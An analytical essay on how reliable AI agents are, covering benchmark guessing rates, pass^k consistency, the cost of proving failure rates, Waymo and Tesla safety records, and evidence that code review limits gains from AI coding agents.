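| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |

The Claude figure comes from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and the two GPT figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Claude and both GPT models ran at their maximum effort setting.

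A guessing rate of 59% doesn't mean that 59% of a model's answers are wrong, because it leaves out the questions the model got right. The firm also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Combining the published scores gives a fuller picture of three models, rounded to the nearest percent:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Right when it gave a full answer |
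|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 76% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 93% |

Claude Fable 5.1 gives the most correct answers, but a user who can't check them would probably be better off with Gemini 4 Carbon. Just over 90% of Gemini's full answers are correct, or about one nine of reliability, and it leaves most of the other questions unanswered, for someone to look up.

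OpenAI's models have improved quickly on this measure. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is higher, at 59%, but Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the test in October, removing questions that had become too easy and adding new ones. The increase therefore doesn't prove that the trend has reversed.

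An automatic check can encourage guessing. If a checker gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so training on such scores favours guessing. The net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50% likely to be right.

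Factual questions are only a partial guide to agents, which can often look things up. But agents also have trouble recognising when to change course. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes 18 analytical tasks in which the right decision is to divert the work instead of going ahead. Eleven of 13 agents had no task on which they got every decision right in all three attempts (a pass^3 of zero), and the best agent had only two. GLM-5.3-Flash failed every attempt at all 18, so the Princeton formula would give it a perfect score for outcome consistency.

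### Would better models make reliability scores unnecessary?

One objection to measuring reliability separately from accuracy is that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. Rabanser and colleagues accept this for an agent that never fails, but reply that current agents are far from perfect. As long as agents sometimes fail, two with the same accuracy can differ as much as A and B do.

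Their reply holds even at much higher success rates:

| Average success rate | pass^5 if the same tasks always fail | pass^5 if every task is equally likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 99% | 95.1% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The gap between the success rate for one run and the rate for five successful runs in a row shrinks from 31 points to 0.4. Even in the last row, though, five runs are about five times as likely to include a failure as a single run, if failures are spread evenly. For a company that repeats the same jobs every month, that means 0.7 fewer nines of reliability over five runs than in a single run.

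Another objection is that people sometimes want variety. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time is consistent but not very useful. Rabanser and colleagues answer that users can leave out any measure that doesn't suit their purpose. This is a good reason to treat the overall score with caution, since it rewards an agent for working the same way each time, whatever the job. The billing company should care much more about whether the invoices are right every month than about whether the agent read the files in the same order.

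The researchers concede that two benchmarks are a narrow sample of what agents do. They also used only one set of tools and instructions for each benchmark, and a different setup could change the results. The newer tests cover more kinds of work and more recent models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, but most of them measure only whether agents succeed repeatedly. They don't show whether the latest models have become better at handling reworded requests or recognising their own failures.

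Five runs per task are also too few to detect a third nine. An agent with a 99% chance of success on a task will pass all five runs 95% of the time, and one with a 99.9% chance will do so 99.5% of the time. Telling them apart takes far more trials. This hardly matters yet for the agents in the Princeton study, because even the most accurate one succeeded only 80% of the time, short of the 90% needed for the first nine.

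## What each further nine costs to reach and to prove

Karpathy's claim that every nine takes the same amount of work describes a particular curve. If each nine takes an amount of work w, then after a total of W the failure rate q is

q = 10^(−W/w)

so failures fall exponentially as the work goes on. Many things improve more slowly than this and follow a power law, q = c × W^(−a), where c and a are constants. A tenfold cut in failures then multiplies the total work so far by 10^(1/a). That is 10 if a is 1. It is 100 if a is one half, as when someone estimates an average from random samples and the error shrinks with the square root of their number.

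This table gives the total work, counting the first nine as one unit:

| Nines | Same work for every nine | Power law, a = 1 | Power law, a = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 3 | 3 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The laws are easy to confuse because companies grow. Suppose a is 1, and a company hires people and buys computers so fast that its total work grows tenfold every two years. It will gain a nine every two years, and its engineers may well conclude that each nine takes the same amount of work. Karpathy didn't say how much more data, computing or staff Tesla needed for the later of its two or three nines, so his recollection is consistent with either law.

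### Finding bugs takes longer than fixing them

Software engineers have better data. In 1993 two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reproduced results from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who repeatedly ran a program until it failed, removed the bug and started again. The last two columns convert the failure rates:

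| Bugs removed | Inputs on which the program fails | Nines | Average inputs until the next failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.01 | 1 |
| 2 | 10.7% | 1.0 | 9 |
| 3 | 0.26% | 2.6 | 384 |
| 4 | 0.21% | 2.7 | 475 |
| 5 | 0.12% | 2.9 | 850 |
| 6 | 0.077% | 3.1 | 1,306 |

Butler and Finelli fit an exponential curve to these figures, in which every fix cuts the failure rate to about a quarter. Each nine then takes 1.6 fixes, however many nines the program already has, which is the march of nines if work is measured in bugs fixed. Across the six programs in the experiment, the number of fixes per nine ranges from 0.6 to 4.2. But the curve overstates how much the later fixes helped. The second and third fixes took this program from almost no nines to 2.6, and the next three together added only half a nine.

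Finding the bugs follows a different law, a power law with a = 1, in which each nine takes ten times as much testing as the one before. A program that fails on one input in 1,000 needs about 1,000 test inputs to reveal the next failure, and one that fails on one in 10,000 needs about 10,000. Butler and Finelli extended their curve and calculated that this program would need 23 bugs fixed before its chance of failing in ten hours fell to one in a billion. Finding the 23rd bug alone would take 340,000 years at ten inputs a second.

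Developers find failures much faster when a product has many users. If customers give an agent a million jobs a day and it has three nines of reliability, it fails 1,000 times a day, which is more failures than its developers can study. But they can only study the failures that someone notices. A customer who gets a wrong invoice will probably phone the billing company, whereas a bad report on Brazil may go unnoticed for years. The idea that each nine takes the same amount of work is therefore most plausible for popular, checkable tasks, where finding the next failure takes almost no effort.

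When researchers give a neural network more training data or computing and change nothing else, its error usually falls as a power law, often with an exponent below one half. At an exponent of one third, each further nine would require 1,000 times as much data. Developers can do better than this by changing the method or by collecting examples of the cases the model gets wrong. These curves also mostly measure errors on single predictions, and a small improvement in single predictions can greatly improve performance on a long task. The curves are a good reason not to rely on more data alone, but we can't use them to predict how quickly agents will gain nines.

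### Proving a failure rate

A company also has to find out whether its agent has reached a nine. Suppose the agent completes n trial jobs without a failure. If its true failure rate were q, the chance of such a clean run would be (1 − q)ⁿ. Once that chance is down to 5%, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below q. Solving for n gives

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − q) ≈ 3/q

| Claim to prove | Trials needed if none fails | Trials needed if one fails | Cost of a clean run at $25 per trial |
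|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 300 | 470 | $7,500 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,700 | $75,000 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,000 | $750,000 |

The last column uses the earlier prices of $5 for the agent and $20 for a human check. The human check missed one failure in ten, so the company really needs about 3,300 trials to prove three nines, which would cost $83,000. With a $1 AI check that misses half of the failures, it would need 6,000 trials but pay only $36,000. Cheap checking makes reliability cheaper to prove, provided the company knows what share of failures the check misses.

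An agent that only just has three nines has a 5% chance of passing this test, which requires 3,000 jobs without a failure. An agent with four nines has a 74% chance. So to have a good chance of proving three nines at the first attempt, a developer needs an agent with nearly four nines.

The rule also assumes that the trial jobs resemble the real ones and that the agent stays the same. Strictly, the count restarts with every new model. If the billing company gives its agent 500 jobs a month and switches to a better model every three months, no model will ever complete 3,000 jobs.

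### Aircraft and cars

The standards for aircraft are much higher. Butler and Finelli consider a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, it would run for about ten billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to appear.

They also reject the shortcut of having separate teams write the same program and using the majority answer, which resembles voting among agents. When Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent. To rely on voting, engineers would have to show that two versions almost never fail together, which takes as much testing as proving the reliability of the whole system.

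Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* likewise argues that the reliability levels anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Ashmore's *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) is slightly more hopeful and shows that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one useful case, though probably not in all.

Testing is much easier when a system acts rarely and testers can run it quickly. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a system that handles one input a month would need about 16 days of testing instead of a million years, if testers could run each input in a tenth of a second. The billing company's month-end run is a little like this, since many copies of the agent could rehearse it at the same time. But 3,000 different months would take 250 years of records, so the company would have to invent most of them, and invented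 months may lack the odd cases that cause failures.

Cars have to drive their test miles in real time. Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety* (2016) applied the same rule to road deaths, of which the United States had 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries would take about 4 million miles without one. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, researchers would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years with the same hundred cars. Measuring the failure rate of an agent with three nines to the same precision would take 96,000 jobs.

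Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't prove driverless cars safe before people use them. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) describes the resulting dilemma. Selling the cars before they are as safe as human drivers might improve them sooner and save more lives overall, but a backlash after a crash could stop the industry.

### The self-driving record

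Around 2014, a friend at Google's self-driving project, now Waymo, gave Karpathy a ride around Palo Alto. Karpathy told Patel that the drive was perfect and that he had thought the technology was very close. By the rule for clean runs, one perfect ride shows only that the failure rate is below 95%.

Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles and one year to drive the next 10 million (Kothari, *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*). In February 2023, Waymo (2023) reported that its first million miles with no one at the wheel included two collisions that a human driver would typically report to the police. Two collisions in a million miles are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 0.2 and 7 per million miles. The national rate for human drivers, 3.3, falls within that range, so a million miles was too little driving to show that the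 cars were safer than human drivers.

Waymo's driverless record is now much longer. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025) covers driving through September 2025, and by June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles. That is almost Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but their figure requires that nobody died in any of those miles, and Waymo's safety page counts deaths together with serious injuries. The evidence on that combined measure is strong, with about three Waymo crashes compared with about 58 expected for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

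Successive updates from Waymo, Waymo (2026) and Waymo's safety page make it possible to look for further nines:

| Driverless miles so far | Fewer crashes with serious injury or death than human drivers | Fewer crashes with any injury |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 92% | 82% |
| 220 million | 94% | 82% |
| 271 million | 95% | 82% |

The middle column improves by about 0.2 nines but is based on a handful of crashes. The right-hand column, which is based on about 180, doesn't improve. Waymo's page previously listed 0.74 injury crashes per million miles and now lists 0.67, a gain of 0.04 nines.

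One reason is that Waymo doesn't control the other cars. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 404. But 88 of its roughly 180 injury crashes were front-to-rear collisions, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind. If Waymo eliminated every other kind of injury crash, it would gain only 0.3 nines.

The task has also become harder. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes cars that keep meeting situations they aren't prepared for as the service spreads to 15 US cities. A crash rate that stays steady while Waymo adds new streets may hide progress on the old ones. Karpathy's march of nines assumes a fixed task, but the task usually changes as a successful product expands.

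The comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo, although outsiders can reproduce it from federal crash reports. An independent study found a smaller advantage, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The cars are therefore between half a nine and 1.3 nines better than people, depending on which crashes are counted.

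Tesla has much less driverless experience. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'* (Compton, 2026) reports that on its July 2026 earnings call, the company cited more than 380,000 miles without a notable incident. That only puts the rate of notable incidents below about 8 per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers in Austin have 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, which would give them a 29% chance of driving 380,000 miles without one.

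The driverless total had passed one million miles by September 3, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). On December 2, Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari points out that these may include miles with a human supervisor.

Crashes have increased too. Tesla's new Cybercab, a taxi without a steering wheel, had eight in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The details in Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* are less alarming than the total. Four of the crashes happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver.

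Crash rates also leave out how much help the cars get. Karpathy told Patel that remote staff do more than people might expect, so companies have partly moved the driver out of sight, though he admitted he didn't know the specifics of Waymo's system. A car that stops and asks a person which lane to take counts as a success, so these figures measure the car and its remote staff together. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical commentary on Tesla's federal crash reports, counts five interventions by remote operators and finds that robotaxi crashes rose faster than miles driven.

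### Is driving a fair comparison?

Patel raised several objections to using cars as a guide to agents. Much of the decade went into teaching cars to see and to respond sensibly to slightly unfamiliar situations, such as a person waving traffic down the road. Language models already have much of this general understanding. Moving an agent into a new line of work might then resemble taking a finished self-driving car to a new city, which is hard but doesn't take ten years.

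Karpathy accepted that models have more general intelligence than a system built just for driving, and that building a special-purpose system may even be harder in some ways. But he doubted how much models can do without extra work, because they are still fallible and have many gaps. Waymo's experience suggests that even bringing a self-driving system to a new city takes a lot of work.

Patel also raised the common view that self-driving took so long because a crash does so much harm, which suggests that agents could spread faster where mistakes do little harm. Karpathy had already argued that the damage from a mistake in serious software has almost no limit, and he now added that software engineering is much broader than driving, which is a single task. His point about damage is right for some software but not for much of what agents do. Nobody can undo a crash, but the billing company can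 test a change on a copy of its database and undo it if the invoices come out wrong.

Karpathy conceded more about the cost of expansion. Patel observed that building another car costs far more than running another session with a model. A car also has to react within a fraction of a second, so its model has to be small. Karpathy called the first point right and the second roughly right, and said that bits are "a million times easier" than anything in the physical world. He still expected laws, insurance and public attitudes to slow agents down, and wondered what the equivalent of people putting traffic cones on Waymo cars would be.

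Karpathy also rejected the premise that self-driving had taken a decade, because it wasn't finished. The first demonstrations date from the 1980s. In October 2025, Waymo still had few cars, and he thought that was because they were uneconomical. A year later it had 4,000 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (DiMauro, 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*). Kothari puts Tesla's fleet at more than 1,300.

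Waymo's expansion has sped up, but its economics remain doubtful. In September 2026 it gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California, a state record, but nearly half of its miles there carried no passenger, according to an analysis of the regulator's data in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). AI agents have no equivalent of these empty miles.

### Are agents gaining nines faster than cars did?

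Karpathy's forecast that agents would need about a decade to do an employee's or intern's work was partly intuition. He told Patel that after some 15 years in AI he found the problems solvable but difficult, and "it just feels like a decade to me". Besides reliability, he had in mind abilities that agents lacked, such as remembering what a user had taught them.

Four months later, Karpathy said that coding agents had basically worked since December 2025. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, also shortened its forecasts. Everyone who wrote its update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow things down. That job is harder than an intern's, and the forecast date is about eight years earlier than Karpathy's. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding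 up one lab's research. An agent can speed up research without many nines of reliability if researchers check its results.

Coding agents could also have started to "basically work" without gaining many nines. In the earlier delegation example with a human check and a $2,000 loss, delegating was cheaper than paying a developer once the agent succeeded more than 54% of the time. An agent that improves from 45% to 65% passes that threshold but gains only 0.2 nines. A taxi that completed 65% of its rides safely would be useless. Coding agents spread so quickly partly because programmers could easily catch their failures, so the agents needed fewer nines than cars did.

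Comparing the speed of progress requires a common unit. A rate of failures per mile can't be set against a rate per job, but a tenfold cut means the same in both:

| Evidence | Time per nine |
|---|---|
| Tesla, 2017 to 2022, from Karpathy's memory | 1.7 to 2.5 years |
| Agents, METR's trend with a constant failure rate | about 1 year |
| Agents, METR's trend with a logistic curve | about 18 months |
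| Agents in the Princeton study, March 2024 to May 2026 | at least 3.5 years |

The last row compares the study's least accurate agent, at 16.7%, with its most accurate, at 80%. The gain is at most 0.6 nines in 26 months. The Princeton tests are small, but they include customer service and web research, while METR's tasks are mostly software work that a program can score. The two sets of results differ in the direction that the verifiability claim predicts, although the tasks differ in many other ways.

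In coding and similar work, agents are probably gaining nines faster than Tesla did, but at most about twice as fast. There is no good evidence that they are gaining them faster in other work. Even the coding estimate depends on extrapolation, because METR measures success at 50% and 80%, both below the first nine. Karpathy counted a demo as the first nine, and Tesla gained two or three more after it. To match that, an agent would have to go from 90% to at least 99.9%, and a tester would need about 3,000 jobs without a failure to confirm it.

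## Where checking slows software teams

Coding agents caught on early because programmers could spot their mistakes, but spotting them takes programmers' time. At the billing company, a fix to the sales-tax code goes through four stages on its way to customers:

| Stage | What happens | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | A developer, an agent or both edit the code | The developer, if one is watching |
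| Commit | The author saves a bundle of related changes with a short description | The author, perhaps after running some tests |
| Pull request | The author proposes adding the commits to the shared code | The test suite, then usually another developer, who can ask for revisions |
| Release | The team packages the accepted changes as a new version | Often testers or security staff, and whoever decides to ship |

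AI coding tools now do more work before a person checks it. Autocomplete, which arrived in 2022, suggests the next bit of code, and the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. Interactive agents, in use since early 2025, edit many files at a time while the developer watches. Autonomous agents open the pull request themselves, so the reviewer may be the first person to read the code.

### Far more code, a few more releases

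Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured the effect of all three kinds of tool on more than 100,000 developers who use GitHub, the main site for sharing code. In a matched event study, they paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similar one who was active on the same date a year earlier, and compared how their weekly output changed. They avoided controls from the same year because some of these may have been using AI privately.

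This table shows the gains 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over:

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
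| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | about 30% |

The last column adds the other three, although the autocomplete users adopted their tools in 2022 and the agent users adopted theirs in 2025. The 30% figure for releases excludes autonomous agents because the economists couldn't isolate the agents' contribution.

The percentages are averages of individual developers' gains, so they overstate the effect on total output. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises only 11%. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active.

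People may also adopt a tool just as they start a busy project. To check this, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular non-AI programming tool. Commits stayed 23% higher after developers adopted it, so busy periods could explain some of the gain from AI tools, but not most of it.

The figure for releases is the least certain. Claude Code users released 29% more often, while the gains for users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's interactive agent were close to zero. Counting releases can also miss real progress, because releases vary in size. A team that ships every second Friday will make 26 releases a year however many features it finishes.

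### The weak-link model

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines human effort with the previous stage's output. If AI speeds up one stage but people do the same amount of work at the next, that human work limits how much total output grows.

How much they hold it back depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily a surplus of one input makes up for a shortage of the other. At σ = 0, code and human effort are like left and right shoes, and extra code is useless without extra effort. With a high σ, plenty of code can stand in for scarce effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A, this stage's output grows by a factor of

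[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is the weight of the previous stage's output, and 1 − θ is the weight of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate σ at 0.25, so ρ is −3.

With equal weights, doubling the AI's output raises the total by 21%, since (0.5 × 2⁻³ + 0.5)^(−1/3) = 1.21. If the AI's output were unlimited, the first term would vanish and the total would rise by only 26%, since 0.5^(−1/3) = 1.26.

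Equal weights are just an illustration. The weight that best fits the data is θ = 0.75, which gives 43% for doubling and 59% for unlimited output. But those are the gains at the next stage, and the model has five steps between lines of code and a release. Demirer and colleagues chose θ and σ to fit autocomplete, which helps only with writing. Applying their formula one step at a time gives the model's figures in this table:

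| Output | Autocomplete, measured | Autocomplete, model | Interactive agents, measured | Model, if those agents only wrote code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files | 51% | 54% | 187% | 58% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% | 109% | 32% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% | 65% | 20% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% | 26% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% | 20% | 9% |

In the model, unlimited code would also raise releases by about 9%, so autocomplete had already delivered nearly everything that faster writing alone could. Interactive agents managed 20%, which suggests that they also help people with later stages, for example by summarising a change for the reviewer. (Their users may also differ from the people who adopted autocomplete in 2022.)

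The economists call the model "highly stylized". They fit its two adjustable numbers to five data points from one tool. Its "human effort" also includes design, coordination and the decision to ship, and the study has no data on how long anyone spent reviewing. The shrinking gains show that something after the code is written slows software development, but not how much of the delay comes from checking.

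### Longer queues at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, study review directly. Their data come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks engineering teams' work. Firms adopted AI agents at different times, so the economists could compare changes at firms that had adopted them with changes at firms that hadn't yet.

In their August 2026 version, which covers 718 firms, agents raised pull requests by 23%, but had no clear effect on finished work. They measured finished work by resolved issues, meaning tasks in the firm's tracking system whose code is in use. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises their November version, which has data up to August 2026 on 720,542 engineers at 655 firms:

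| Measure | Change after a firm adopts agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from pull request to approval | +56.1% |
| Wait for a reviewer | +59.9% |
| Time from start of review to approval | +58.5% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Labour spent on coding | −22.7% |
| Labour spent on review | +43.4% |
| Resolved issues | +13.7% (borderline significant) |
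| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Finished work therefore rose about two-fifths as much as pull requests did. The firms were probably not just taking on bigger tasks, because in the August version Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue should take and found that the average prediction did not change.

The estimate for finished work may still be changing. The August version ruled out a gain of more than 12%, and three months later the estimate was 13.7%. Agents may have improved, firms may have learned to use them, or the difference may be noise from a changed sample.

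The longer approval times are only weak evidence that teams are getting less done, because delayed pull requests still get approved. Waiting times also rise faster than the workload. In the simplest model of a queue, a team that can review ten pull requests a day takes an average of a third of a day to clear each one if seven arrive daily, and half a day if eight arrive. The time rises 50% when the workload rises 14%, even though the team still reviews every pull request.

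Output suffers if the backlog keeps growing, if developers sit idle while they wait, or if more code needs redoing. Chen and Stratton found that a larger share of changes needed revisions after firms adopted agents, which is evidence of the third problem. So some of the missing output probably comes from worse code, which review exposed but didn't cause.

Woodruff had argued a few days earlier that most teams respond to the increase in code by approving it without really reading it. After reading the paper, Woodruff withdrew the claim and concluded that the typical firm "responds by reading harder". Review labour rose by 43.4% and lines of code by 44%, so labour per line hardly changed. If the two estimates are comparable, they support a weaker conclusion, that reviewers read more code about as carefully as before.

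Moving people from writing code to reviewing it also raises the weak-link model's ceiling on output gains, which is 26% if nobody moves. Once code is unlimited, output grows in proportion to the human effort at the next stage. With equal weights, 43.4% more reviewing would raise the ceiling to 81%.

But firms can't freely reassign developers to review unfamiliar code. In Chen and Stratton's data, 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. The billing company could ask its website developers to review changes to the tax calculation, but they would be slow at first and would probably miss things. If agents write most of the new code, fewer people will know it from having written it. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts this shortage of experienced checkers.

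Chen and Stratton also simulate the years to 2031. If review doesn't speed up, software output rises by 57.8% and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Over five years, those increases equal growth of about 10% and 35% a year. The simulation estimates the gain from faster review, but the second scenario assumes that review can speed up that much.

### How carefully do people review?

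Data from Meta also show reviewers under pressure. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, reports that the number of changes per developer there rose by 51% in a year and the lines per change rose by 106%, so each developer produced about three times as much code. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

Some evidence suggests that code review has become more superficial. Reviewsaur's *The State of Code Review 2026* (2026) covers 77,949 pull requests in 261 repositories. In 62% of approvals, the reviewer wrote nothing. Within the same repositories, that share had risen 8.5 points since early 2022, after no change in the years before. Reviewers gave very large code changes a quarter as much attention per line as mid-sized ones.

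This doesn't necessarily contradict Chen and Stratton's finding of more comments per change, because reviewers could be writing many comments on a few bad changes and approving the rest without any. An approval without comments may also follow a careful reading of good code. Reviewsaur found only 509 approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the code. It sells a tool that quizzes people on changes before they approve them, so it has a reason to make approvals without comments look alarming.

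In November 2026, the publication LeadDev released a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, which Kerner (2026), in *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, describes. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. These are some of the answers:

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Review capacity is the biggest bottleneck in delivering software | 45% |
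| Reviews have slowed since the organisation adopted AI | 38% |
| Reviews have sped up | 25% |
| Developers manually review most or all AI-written code | 82% |
| Reviewers understand a change's intent, but not every detail | 58% |
| Reviewers mostly check that the code runs and passes tests | 11% |
| The organisation relies on AI agents to review code those agents wrote | 47% |
| The organisation tracks defects that reach customers | 22% |

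Most of the organisations in the 47% still read the code. Since 82% of respondents review most of it by hand, at least 29% must have given both answers. The 11% are more worrying, because a reviewer who only confirms that the tests pass adds almost nothing to the tests, and as we have seen, bad code can pass tests.

Developers can also be wrong about their own speed. *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* recounts METR's randomised 2025 trial, in which developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI than without it but believed they had been 20% faster. The trial tested experienced open-source developers using early-2025 tools, so the slowdown is weak evidence about today's agents. Demirer and colleagues found that the gain in commits among early Claude Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Still, the developers'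 misjudgement of their own speed is a good reason to trust records of approval times over survey answers about them.

### Will AI review remove the bottleneck?

Demirer and colleagues think review may be a temporary limit. Each generation of tools has helped with a later stage than the one before, and the researchers expect the gap between code and releases to narrow if AI takes over more review. Eastwood's summary for MIT's business school, *AI boosts worker productivity*, also reports that they expect better AI to address the bottlenecks.

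AI review is already common, but there is little evidence that it has helped much. According to Woodruff, 79.1% of the firms in Chen and Stratton's data had adopted AI review tools, yet people still did most of the reviewing and approvals took longer. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 people at a large software company, in which those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up with pull requests.

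Neither result shows that AI review is useless. Teams with the longest queues have the most reason to try it, which could hide a benefit. Approvals at the 655 firms might have slowed more without it. To find out, a company would have to give AI review to some teams at random and compare them with the rest.

The way companies use AI review also limits how much time it can save. In the LeadDev survey, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what an AI review tool flags. This removes false alarms, but it can't catch errors the tool missed. If the person also reads the rest of the change to find those, the tool has saved little reading. Otherwise, the company is relying on the tool to have a low false acceptance rate, and none of these studies measured that rate.

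Letting some changes through without a human reviewer saves the most review time. With 35.7% more pull requests, a company would have to let through about 26% of the new total for people to review only as many as before. CodeRabbit's chief executive, Harjot Gill, told Kerner that the company ships most of its own low-risk changes without human review. If a developer ships risky changes without asking for a review, the company sends that person's changes to a human reviewer until their record improves.

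Under the delegation rule, this makes sense when a missed error would do little harm and the company can tell that in advance. The billing company could let an agent correct a typo on its help page without a reviewer, but not change how it rounds sales tax. Telling such changes apart is hard. In the LeadDev survey, 68% of respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny, and only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how far the damage from a change could spread.

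*Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that a developer working alone on a product without users has a very different problem from a team maintaining a ten-year-old application. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, describes a "software factory" model in which nobody writes or reviews the code and automatic checks do all the validation. But most teams have an existing product and a mix of human and AI contributors, which Cate compares to self-driving cars sharing the road with human drivers. Cate tried a more modest approach for such a team, using Claude to study its best reviewers and build an automatic check that a pull request must pass before a person reviews it.

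A filter like that could reduce the load on reviewers without replacing them. The developers in Murphy-Hill's study also favoured moving work back to the code's author. Many of their complaints were about colleagues who submitted AI-written code without taking responsibility for it. If whoever prompted the agent has to read and test the result first, reviewers get fewer bad changes, but someone at the company still has to do the checking.

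### Is checking the real problem?

Review can't be the whole explanation, because the extra software that passed review often attracted few users. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in several marketplaces. Apple's App Store received between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. But each month's new apps collected roughly the same total number of ratings in their first three months. The share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%.

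The economists' conclusion that the additional apps are mostly not reaching users is slightly too strong. If the 86% also holds for the 100,000 apps of April 2026, about 14,000 of them will get ten ratings or more, compared with at most 10,500 in a month before the boom. So more apps are probably getting a small audience, though total use hasn't grown. We can't tell from the data whether the rest are bad or people have no time for more apps. The data also don't cover software that companies write for themselves, like the billing program.

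Within companies, coordination may matter as much as review. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* lists product decisions, design reviews, quality assurance, compliance, infrastructure and release processes as the real limits on shipping. It cites data from CircleCI, which runs automated tests for developers, showing a lot of activity in unfinished work but flat or falling activity in the main version of the code. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies that are all Anthropic customers, reports that the most valuable uses of AI at these companies often involved reorganising roles and workplaces.

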